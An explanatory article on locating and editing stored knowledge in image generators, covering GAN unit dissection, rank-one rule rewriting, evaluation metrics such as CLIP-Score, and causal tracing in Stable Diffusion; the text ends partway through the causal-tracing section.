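# Where factual knowledge is stored in image generation models

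## How image generators work and what it means for one to store a fact

A text-to-image generator is a neural network, or several in a row, that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Its makers train it on very large collections of captioned images, and it retains only a set of numbers, called weights, from that training. Some prompts leave out something the picture needs. "A portrait of the President of the United States" gives an office but no name, and the generator has to draw some face. If it draws somebody who has held the office, the link between office and person must come from the weights, because it isn't in the prompt. Researchers have tried to find out where in the weights such links are stored, and whether anyone can change one without retraining the whole network.

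### From prompt to portrait

A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A text encoder then recomputes these vectors so that each reflects the words around it. Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models used in many location studies, takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this encoder as 12 blocks in which a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "President of the United States", the vector for "States" can therefore reflect the whole phrase, while the vector for "President" cannot reflect the country. For this reason, researchers looking for where facts are stored pay special attention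 to the last subject token, the final token of the phrase that names the subject.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved this process from pixels to a smaller "latent" grid. During training, an encoder compresses each image into such a grid. At a factor of 8, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. When the model generates a picture, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels after the last denoising step.

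To train the denoising network, developers mix a known amount of noise into a compressed image and have the network predict that noise from the mixture and the caption. Training reduces the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed image, $c$ is the set of vectors the text encoder produces from the caption, $\epsilon$ is the random noise and $t$ is the step. The mixture of image and noise at step $t$ is $z_t$, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains in it, falling towards zero as $t$ grows. The denoising network, with weights $\theta$, is $\epsilon_\theta$. The double bars with their exponent denote the squared length of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise and steps.

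This loss does not measure whether an image is factually correct. The model learns to associate a face with "President of the United States" only because captions with those words appeared with pictures of that face often enough for the association to lower the error. A generator whose training images come mostly from one presidency will probably keep drawing that president after a successor takes office.

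At generation time the network starts from pure noise and makes a fresh prediction at every step. Stable Diffusion predicts twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The prompt enters these predictions through attention, the operation on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer:

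$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

In cross-attention, each row of $Q$ is the query of one image position, each row of $K$ is the key of one prompt token, and each row of $V$ is that token's value. The matrix $W_Q$ computes the queries from the vectors of the image positions, while $W_K$ and $W_V$ compute the keys and values from the text encoder's token vectors. The product $QK^{\top}$ (the $\top$ turns rows into columns) compares every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the results in a workable range, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Each image position then receives the weighted average of the values, so the keys help determine which tokens it draws on, and the values determine what it receives from them. For example, if a position where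 a face is forming gives "States" a large weight, the value that $W_V$ computes from that token's vector contributes heavily to what the position receives.

Self-attention uses the same formula, but its queries, keys and values all come from one sequence, so image positions draw on other image positions, or tokens on other tokens. An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the first transformer, this step widened each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and narrowed the vector back to 512. MLP layers matter here because work on language models had located factual associations in them, and researchers wanted to know whether the same was true of image generators.

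An image generator could turn "President of the United States" into a particular face at several points. The text encoder might already give the phrase a vector close to that of the president's name. The value matrices might instead make the conversion. Or the encoder might pass on little more than the meaning of the words, and later image layers might produce the face.

### U-Nets, diffusion transformers and GANs

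Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net as the denoising network. It shrinks the latent grid in stages, processes it at its lowest resolution, and then enlarges it again. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the U-Net they study. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), the parts of a U-Net have fairly distinct functions: convolutions pick up local features, cross-attention brings in the text, and self-attention supplies context from the rest of the image.

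A diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the latent grid into patches, treats each patch as a token and sends the tokens through a stack of transformer blocks. Designs differ in how they feed the prompt into the network. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines three models. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and keeps cross-attention, with text vectors from the language model T5. SANA has 10 blocks and uses a small, more recent language model as its text encoder. FLUX has 57 blocks and runs text and image tokens through the network side by side.

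*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced that joint design, the multimodal diffusion transformer or MM-DiT. Text and image tokens have separate weight matrices, but every token attends to the keys and values of both, so information also flows from the image back to the text. FLUX adds blocks in which text and image share weight matrices. Esser and colleagues also replaced the usual noising schedule with rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line and has the network predict the direction along that line. This change probably matters little for where facts are stored, but the joint stream matters a good deal, and most current state-of-the-art models have it, according to *TIDE* (2026).

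In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, so a researcher can test what one layer does with "President" by giving that layer a different text and keeping the other layers' input the same. In an MM-DiT, the text vectors change from block to block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses. Halfway through FLUX, the vector at "President" already contains information from the image and from the weights of earlier blocks, so it is less clear what would count as finding a fact "in the text" or "in the image network".

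Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are older and simpler to run. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator turns a random vector into an image in one pass, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The discriminator is trained to judge images correctly, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misjudges. The original GAN takes no prompt, so it can't be given text to complete with a fact. Researchers can instead look in its weights for information about how churches, trees or faces look and which of them appear together.

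### Facts and other visual knowledge

Researchers who study where image generators store knowledge use the word "knowledge" broadly. Basu and colleagues trace objects, artistic styles, colours and actions, then edit styles, objects and facts with a single method. Zarei and colleagues study six kinds of knowledge: artistic styles, celebrities, sensitive content, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals. Nearly all the prompts in these studies name what the model should generate. For "The Batman walking through a desert", the model needs weights that hold Batman's appearance, but it doesn't have to work out who should appear, because Batman is already named in the prompt.

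The portrait of the president requires two further links, one from the office to a person and another from that person to a face. Here, a fact means an association that the prompt leaves unstated and the image must supply. How a named style, object or character looks is visual knowledge. A celebrity's name is a borderline case, since the prompt gives the name but the face must come from the model's weights. *EruDiff* (2026) similarly distinguishes explicit prompts from implicit ones that require world knowledge, and describes diffusion models as good at explicit prompts but factually unreliable on implicit ones.

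An election changes the link from an office to a person but not the link from that person to a face. When Basu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion in 2023, they treated Donald Trump as the outdated answer for US president and Joe Biden as the correct one, but by January 2025 the Biden answer was also outdated. The two links may also be stored in different parts of the network, so we can only assume that evidence about Van Gogh's style or the look of a bicycle applies to facts like who is president. The study's main tracing experiments include no facts of this kind, which appear only at the editing stage.

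### Four meanings of "stored here"

Someone who says that a layer stores a fact may have any of four tests in mind.

Readout tests whether the information can be recovered from the layer's activations, the vectors it produces while running. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) contains an example, though for word order rather than a fact. The experiment took 230,000 tokens from image captions, compared each token's encoded vector with average vectors for the same token at each position, and guessed the position from the closest match. In all three text encoders tested, the guess was exactly right for most tokens. This shows that the encoded vectors contain information about position, but not that the image network uses it.

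Restoration tests whether one layer's activations are enough to bring back the right picture. Basu and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's words, so that the picture came out wrong, and then copied in one layer's activations from a run without noise. Some U-Net layers could restore the right picture even when the entire text encoding was noisy. But the copied activations also depend on every earlier layer in the clean run. A success therefore shows that the information has reached that layer by that stage of the computation, but the weights that produced it may be earlier in the model.

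A removal test disables a layer, or withholds the relevant words from it, to see whether the face disappears. Zarei and colleagues gave chosen blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and gave the other blocks the original. If Batman disappears, drawing him depends on the name reaching the chosen blocks. This doesn't show that those blocks store his appearance, because he would also disappear if they only passed the name along.

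In an editing experiment, researchers change a model's weights and check whether the fact changes in its output. The presidential update altered one matrix in the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and the model then drew Biden when prompted for the president. This shows that changing the layer can change the fact, but not that the layer stored the face or even the old link between the office and the previous president. The edit may only have made the vector for the office resemble the vector for Biden's name, while the image network still draws both men as it did before.

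The four tests can disagree even in a very simple network, because a fact doesn't have to be stored in exactly one layer. If two layers each hold a full copy of the fact, restoring either one brings the face back, but removing only one changes nothing. If the face needs contributions from five layers at once, removing any one of them destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

Editing has drawn the sharpest criticism because many studies use it to confirm a location they found by other means. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of language models, lists three questions that a successful edit at the predicted site leaves open: whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the location signal, whether that site was necessary, and whether another would have worked better. Basu and colleagues can answer part of this, because they applied the same edit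 to the text encoder's other eleven self-attention layers and the output did not change as intended. They compared only self-attention layers, so an edit in an MLP layer or in the U-Net might work equally well.

Images that a model has memorised whole from its training data also complicate the question of where it stores facts. *Finding DoRI* (2025) constructed many different text vectors that all trigger the same memorised picture, and found that they produce widely different activations in every type of layer examined. It concludes that such pictures only appear to be located in particular layers. Facts, such as who holds an office, may behave differently from memorised pictures. Still, a location found with one wording of a prompt could reflect how the network processes that wording rather than where the fact is stored, which is a reason to test each fact with several wordings.

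### Judging whether the image shows the fact

Restoration, removal and editing all produce images, and researchers must check whether these show the right person. Human raters can do this for dozens of images, but for thousands, researchers usually use one of two automatic measures.

CLIP-Score compares an image with a text by using CLIP to turn each into a vector. The score is $w\cdot\max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),0)$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the text's vector, $\mathbf{v}$ is the image's vector and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is larger when the vectors point in more similar directions. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the measure, set $w=2.5$ to stretch raw similarities over a more readable range. Some later papers leave this factor out, which is why comparable images score about 0.75 in one paper and about 0.3 in another, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains.

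The presidential edit shows how small the changes in CLIP-Score can be. The score against a caption naming Trump as president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score against one naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. These shifts are larger than they look, because the scores appear to be unscaled, and unscaled scores usually run from about zero to 0.4. Comparing the images with only the words "the President of the United States" would have tested whether CLIP itself associates the office with the right man. CLIP-Score can also miss factual errors. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, so the generator and the metric may share an error that the score wouldn't reveal.

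A visual question answering (VQA) check puts a set question about the generated image to a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text. Zarei and colleagues asked one such model, LLaVA, whether the target appeared in each image. They found both this check and CLIP less reliable for artistic style, so they used a dedicated style measure there. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) gives its judge the generated image and the fact it should show, then averages the verdicts over a set of facts. The judge is therefore told who holds an office, but it must still recognise the person in the image, and if it confuses two politicians it will accept a portrait of the wrong one. The study tests unified multimodal models, which both answer in text and generate images. It scores the two abilities separately because knowledge a model can use to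 generate an image may be hard for it to retrieve in text.

### What closed models leave out of reach

All four tests of where a fact is stored require access to a model's internals, because researchers must record activations, overwrite them during a run, or change weight matrices. They cannot do this with models available only through a website or API, so the evidence comes from openly released models such as Stable Diffusion, PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX.

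Outsiders can study the leading closed generators of 2026 only through the images they produce. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's models on four tasks, from plain generation to combining several reference images, and neither model won all four. Arena ranks generators by users' blind votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image list in eleventh place in the last week of November 2026. Such comparisons can show that a model draws the right president, but not whether the text encoder or the last layers of the image network link the prompt to that person.

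## Ablating units and rewriting rules in GANs

Researchers were switching parts of GANs on and off years before anyone tried to trace facts in diffusion models. In an early example, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to remove windows from generated pictures of bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated images and fitted a simple classifier to predict, from one layer's activations, whether a spot lay inside a box. Then they switched off all 200 channels with positive weights in the classifier. The new bedrooms mostly lacked windows, and some had a door or a mirror where the window had been, but image quality fell somewhat. They judged these results by looking at samples and did not count windows.

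### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made such tests systematic. They used Progressive GANs, whose generators start from a 4-by-4 grid of activations and enlarge it through a series of convolutional layers into an image 256 pixels wide. Each generator was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. Every layer contains many units, each of which produces one number per grid location. Most of the experiments were on layer 4, which has 512 units on an 8-by-8 grid.

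Bau and colleagues asked whether a small group of units in layer 4 accounts for the trees while the other units have little to do with them. A readout test would be pointless here because the later layers compute the whole picture from layer 4's output, so that output must contain information about every visible tree.

They began by looking for units that are active where trees appear. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image with an object class, marked the trees in each generated picture. The researchers enlarged a unit's grid to the size of the picture, kept the locations where its activation exceeded a threshold, and measured how well the two regions overlapped:

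$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged grid of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, and $s_c(x)$ is the region of image $x$ that the segmentation network assigns to class $c$. The numerator is the average area covered by both regions, and the denominator is the average area covered by at least one. A perfect match scores 1. In a dining-room generator, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 units in a living-room generator matched sofas.

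Units that match objects cluster in the middle of the network. In a generator of living-room images with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

The method can only find what the segmentation network has a label for. Human annotators agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator, and the automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those. For example, it missed a unit that reliably drew white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the segmentation network had no class for. Distorted images from an older, less realistic bedroom generator also caused the segmentation network to detect "sky" and "ground" indoors.

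### Switching units off

Overlap doesn't show that a unit causes the object. To test that, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units $U$ to zero in one run and to a high value in another, the value being each unit's average activation where the object normally appears. They defined the average causal effect as

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_i)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_a)\right],$$

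where $x_i$ is the image with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the image with them forced off, and the average runs over random vectors $z$ and locations $P$. Nobody could try every set of 20 units out of 512. The researchers therefore gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, searched by gradient descent for strengths with a large effect on the object, penalised large strengths to keep the set small, and kept the top 20.

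In generated conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were also harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the training scenes nearly always contain it, as conference rooms nearly always contain chairs. This explanation is a guess, but whatever the cause, a removal test can fail on an object that the generator can draw.

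A follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured the effect for trees. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees cut tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 generated church scenes. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must contribute to it. In a kitchen generator, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet many kitchens had large windows when that unit's activation was low, which suggests that other units contribute to windows too.

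When the trees disappeared, walls and windows appeared in their place. According to the follow-up paper, this suggests that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. But the roughly ten convolutional layers after layer 4 might instead have generated a plausible wall only once the tree signal was missing.

The best-controlled removal result in *GAN Dissection* comes from switching off units associated with visible flaws. The researchers spent about ten minutes identifying 20 units that were most active in visibly flawed images. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. On 10,000 images that strongly activated these units, switching them off lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human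 raters preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons.

### Where a door can go

Forcing units on showed something that removing them could not, which is that their effect depends on the surrounding image. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to the same fixed values at a single location on the layer-4 grid. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, angle, material and style suited that building. It worked best where there was already a window, and it also worked on brick. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

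The 2020 follow-up repeated the test at every location in 10,000 images, and the outcome was the same. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

The forced signal grew as it passed through the later layers, peaking at layer 12, but it had a much weaker effect on the last layers when the location was in sky or foliage. The researchers could not explain how the later layers suppress it. The 20 units are therefore enough to produce a door only in suitable surroundings. The regularity that doors belong on buildings also depends on how later weights combine the door signal with the activations around it, so a search for door units alone would not have found it.

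### A layer as an associative memory

All these interventions leave the weights unchanged and have to be repeated for every image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights so that every later image would follow a new rule. Their examples include making a church generator draw trees in place of the tops of towers.

They treated a single convolutional layer as a linear associative memory, a device that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described independently in the 1970s. Such a memory is a matrix $W$ that returns a stored value $v$ when multiplied by its key $k$:

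$$v\approx Wk .$$

In a typical layer, the key is the list of 512 numbers that the layer receives at one location. The value is the pattern that the layer adds to the 3-by-3 block of locations around it, with 256 numbers per location, or 2,304 in all. Rearranging the layer's weights into a matrix of 2,304 rows and 512 columns makes the layer look like a table of associations without changing the computation. Bau and colleagues found that one key tends to match similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers, and that its value alone produces a recognisable fragment.

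If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the matrix $W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ returns every value without error, because $k_i^{\top}k_j=0$ for any two different keys. Keys of 512 numbers allow at most 512 such associations. To hold more, the memory has to tolerate some error, and Kohonen chose the matrix with the smallest total squared error. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, that matrix, $W_0$, satisfies

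$$W_0KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}.$$

Now suppose someone wants the key $k_*$, say for a dome, to return a new value $v_*$, say for a spire. The edited matrix $W_1$ should return the new value exactly and disturb the old associations as little as possible. This is a constrained least-squares problem:

$$W_1=\arg\min_W\lVert V-WK\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_*=v_* .$$

The constraint adds one term to the earlier equation, which becomes $W_1KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$, with $\Lambda$ a vector still to be found. Replacing $VK^{\top}$ by $W_0KK^{\top}$, writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ and multiplying by its inverse gives

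$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, $d=C^{-1}k_*$. This vector depends on the key and on the general statistics of keys, which $C$ records, but not on the new value or the values already stored in the layer. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues describe each rule as occupying one line of memory that a user can freely overwrite.

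The formula also implies that the layer's output for any other key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$. The number in brackets is large for keys that share uncommon features with $k_*$ and near zero for most others. An edit based on one example of a dome can therefore change domes in thousands of images while leaving the grass as it was.

The derivation assumes that training has left the layer as an optimal memory for some set of values, but the first equation holds for any matrix $W_0$ if $V$ is set to the layer's current output, $W_0K$. The rank-one update is then the change that makes the requested edit while altering the layer's output as little as possible on average. This can work well whether or not the layer stores anything in the sense of a memory, so its success alone does not show that the layer is one.

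### From one matrix to a real layer

A real layer doesn't stop at multiplication by $W$. It adds biases, sets some numbers to zero, rescales others and, in the StyleGAN2 generators that Bau and colleagues mostly edited, adjusts them for style. No formula gives $\Lambda$ in that case. The researchers kept the direction $d$ from the linear theory and searched for the rest by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1=\arg\min_{\Lambda}\left\lVert v_*-f(k_*;\,W_0+\Lambda d^{\top})\right\rVert ,$$

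where $f$ is the complete layer with its nonlinear steps. A new object usually covers several locations, each with its own key, so they also allowed changes along several directions at once. The rank of the edit is the number of directions. In their main version, they let the layer's weights move freely for ten steps, cut the change back to the permitted directions, and repeated.

Users change a rule by working only with pictures. They copy an object from one generated picture, paste it into another, and mark a few similar places in other pictures to show how widely the rule should apply. In one demonstration, a user pasted a hat onto one horse and marked four other horses' heads. The edited model then drew hats on horses in many poses, although the training pictures contained no horses wearing hats. Applying a change took about eight seconds on one graphics processor.

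### How well the edits worked

The main tests changed domes into spires, domes into trees and closed mouths into open smiles, with 10,000 images for each. A segmentation network counted the dome pixels that had become the intended object, and a classifier counted smiling faces. To measure side effects, the researchers masked the part that was supposed to change and computed LPIPS on the rest of the picture. LPIPS measures visible difference, with zero meaning no difference.

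| Method | Domes to spires | Side effects | Domes to trees | Side effects | Smiling faces | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 | 84.4% | 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 | 90.9% | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 | 85.8% | 0.40 |

Restricting the edits to a few directions made them far more specific. It also made edits to domes more successful, but for smiles the unrestricted edit to the same layer did better, and the restricted one raised the share of smiling faces by only six points, from 78.4% before any edit. Fewer than half of the dome pixels became trees. Realism also suffered a little, and raters found the unedited church more realistic than the one with spires in 63.8% of comparisons, though they split about evenly for smiles.

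Bau and colleagues also compared rewriting with switching off units. The church generator sometimes drew text like the watermarks on stock photographs, and 1,000 images contained 64 visible marks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 units removed all the marks in the middle and left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 left four marks but began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed every mark with little other change, even though its target was an image cleaned by switching off 30 units. In this case, a direction that mixes many units fits the watermark better than any list of single units, so knowledge is not necessarily stored in individual units.

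Another experiment changed how one object affects another, rather than how an object looks. In a kitchen generator, adding a window to a wall also brightened the reflections on a table some distance away. The experiment used 15 pairs of kitchens, with and without windows, to find a rank-one change that would swap bright reflections for dim ones. After the edit, adding windows made the reflections weaker. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no success rate given. Some edits were incomplete. One that removed glasses from faces left the side arms on some of them, along with the distortion the lenses had caused.

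For the reflections, the researchers tried the optimisation at every layer and chose layer 6 because it gave the lowest error. For other edits, they favoured layers where a small patch of activations produces much the same thing on its own as in the full picture. These are sensible ways to choose where to edit, but they don't show that the original rule was confined to the chosen layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* later made the same point about language models.

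### Bicycles with unusual frames

Rashad, Ahmed and Nobari (2021) applied rule rewriting to engineering design in *CreativeGAN*. A GAN learns to imitate its training data, so it seldom produces unusual designs. Rashad and colleagues wanted to find these rare designs and make the GAN produce them often, without a person choosing what to copy.

They trained StyleGAN2 on 4,775 bicycles drawn by users of a design program, plus pictures of separate parts. From 1,000 generated bicycles they selected the 20 most novel. They scored novelty by the distance between a picture and its 50 nearest neighbours in the training data, measured in the internal features of a general-purpose image classifier. A similar score for each pixel showed where the novelty lay, and a segmentation network identified the part, for example the frame or the handlebar. The method then copied that part and used five random generated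 bicycles to determine where such a part belongs. It rewrote layer 6 for frames and layer 8 for handlebars, using rank-15 edits.

New handlebars appeared on other bicycles with little change elsewhere. New frames caused more unwanted changes, often bending the wheels slightly, and the most extreme frame produced some bicycles with distorted frames or no saddle. Average novelty rose in all seven examples by the score used to select the parts, and in six of the seven by a second measure based on structural similarity.

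The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because Rashad and colleagues used the same score to choose the parts and to judge the outcome. A bicycle without a saddle is also unusual, so a higher score needn't mean a better design. They acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether a bicycle is useful, and they tested no design for strength or rideability. The study shows that an edit can spread a shape through a family of drawings, but the generator had learned only from pictures, so its output isn't evidence that the bicycle would work.

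### Rules about appearance

Each of these generators covers a narrow domain, such as churches, horses, faces or kitchens, and takes no prompt, so a user cannot ask it for Notre-Dame or the president. The experiments locate and change regularities of appearance, such as doors going on walls, windows brightening tables and domes sitting on certain roofs, rather than facts about named buildings or people.

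The rank-one update can nevertheless be used in other kinds of networks, because it needs only a layer that multiplies keys by a matrix. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied it to networks that recognise images. With one doctored picture, they made a classifier treat snow on a road as ordinary road, which improved its recognition of vehicles in snow. The change introduced errors on only 3 of 246 other test images containing snow. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (2022) returned to generators. It no longer treated a single layer as a memory, and optimised the network's weights to reproduce shapes that users had warped by hand, typically in 5 to 10 examples.

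In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edit facts in an MLP layer of a language model. They use a constrained least-squares step that they credit to the GAN work. The matrix they edit has no nonlinear step after it, so they can compute $\Lambda$ directly from its formula, without a gradient search. Their key comes from the last token of a subject's name, whereas a GAN's key describes a place in a picture, such as the top of a tower. An edit to the language model can therefore concern a particular landmark or person.

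The key and value matrices of cross-attention in text-to-image generators can be edited in a similar way, since they multiply the vectors of prompt tokens. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, cite both the GAN and the language-model work as forerunners of their closed-form edits to these matrices. However, *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) reports that a straightforward rank-one edit can give poor results in a diffusion model. Its own method for teaching a generator a new object ties the object's keys to those of its broader category and uses a gate to control when the edit takes effect.

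## Corrupting a prompt and restoring one layer at a time

Unlike the GANs in these experiments, text-to-image models take a prompt, so researchers can study them with causal tracing. This means corrupting the words that name the subject, which makes the picture come out wrong, then restoring the internal state of a single layer to see whether the right picture returns. Meng and colleagues had used this method to look for facts in language models, and Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023.

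### Three runs of one prompt

Suppose the caption is "airplane in the style of Van Gogh". In the clean run, the model generates a picture from this caption, and the researchers record each layer's activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that the model looks up for "Van Gogh", before the text encoder processes them. The new picture no longer has the style. The restored run uses the same noisy vectors, but the researchers overwrite one layer's activations with those from the clean run.

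The U-Net runs once or twice at every denoising step, so they repeat the overwriting at every step. The restored run then uses the prediction

$$\hat\epsilon=\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+s\left[\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right],$$

where $\tilde\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net with one layer overwritten, $c$ is the noisy caption, $\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction without a caption, and $s$ sets how far to exaggerate the difference between the two predictions.

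The test on the text encoder happens before any denoising. The researchers run the encoder on a noisy version of the prompt and replace its output at one layer and one token with the output from the clean prompt. They then give the resulting text vectors to an unaltered U-Net.

Statisticians call the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate variable an indirect effect. Here, the intermediate variable is a layer's activations, and Basu and colleagues measured its indirect effect as

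$$\mathrm{IE}=\left|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{restored}},c)-\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x^{\mathrm{corrupted}},c)\,\right|,$$

where each $x$ is a finished picture and $c$ is now the original caption. For a given caption, the corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore, so they dropped the second score and compared layers by the first.

### The captions and the threshold

The probe set has 1,344 captions, which Basu and colleagues built from four templates:

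| Attribute | Example | Captions | How they were built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | a photo of a vase in a room | 168 | 24 objects, 7 locations |
| Style | airplane in the style of Van Gogh | 560 | 80 objects, 7 styles |
| Colour | a blue car | 560 | 80 objects, 7 colours |
| Action | a giraffe eating | 56 | 14 animals, 4 actions |

They also wrote captions about viewpoint and number but left them out of the main analysis. Stable Diffusion often got these attributes wrong even in the clean run, and restoring a layer can't recover an attribute that the clean run didn't get right.

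The 70 U-Net layers consist of 16 self-attention layers, 16 cross-attention layers, 16 MLP layers and 22 residual blocks, which apply convolutions and add the result to their input. Restoring each layer once for each caption would produce about 94,000 pictures, too many for people to judge. Basu and colleagues therefore used human ratings to set a CLIP-Score threshold, and judged the pictures by that threshold.

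For each attribute, raters judged whether the restored pictures for ten prompts were faithful to their captions. The researchers kept the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP-Score over the ten, and took the lowest average as the threshold. On the full probe set, they called a layer "causal" if its CLIP-Score reached that threshold.

The threshold for an attribute is based on ten pictures made with a single layer. It is the lowest score among those the raters always accepted. If they had rejected the picture with that score, the threshold would have been higher and some layers might have been missing from the map. The choice of prompts matters too. When noise hides the word "blue" in "a blue car", the model may still draw a car, which already matches much of the caption. Subtracting the corrupted picture's score would correct for this, but the threshold applies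 to the raw scores. If CLIP happens to recognise the ten test subjects easily, the threshold will be too strict for the rest.

The threshold also turns a continuous score into a yes or no. Scores for faithful and unfaithful pictures differ only slightly, so a layer just below the threshold may have nearly as much effect as one just above it. The ranking of layers is probably more reliable than the number that count as causal.

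### Many layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

In the U-Net, causal layers were spread across the network, and their locations differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network, where the latent grid is smallest, brought back only actions. Restoring a residual block in the second downsampling stage brought back objects, and restoring an MLP layer in the same stage brought back colours.

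Basu and colleagues found the most causal layers in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid. That half contains 39 of the 70 layers, so it would have the most even if causal layers were spread evenly. Their conclusion that cross-attention layers are not causally important is too sweeping, given their own result for actions. Still, it is surprising that restoring residual blocks and self-attention layers worked so well, because the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention.

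The result for the text encoder was much simpler. Of its 24 layers (12 self-attention and 12 MLP), restoring only the first self-attention layer brought back the right picture, and only at the last subject token, for all four attributes. The example pictures suggested the same layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder with 46 layers. Similar tests on language models had mostly pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

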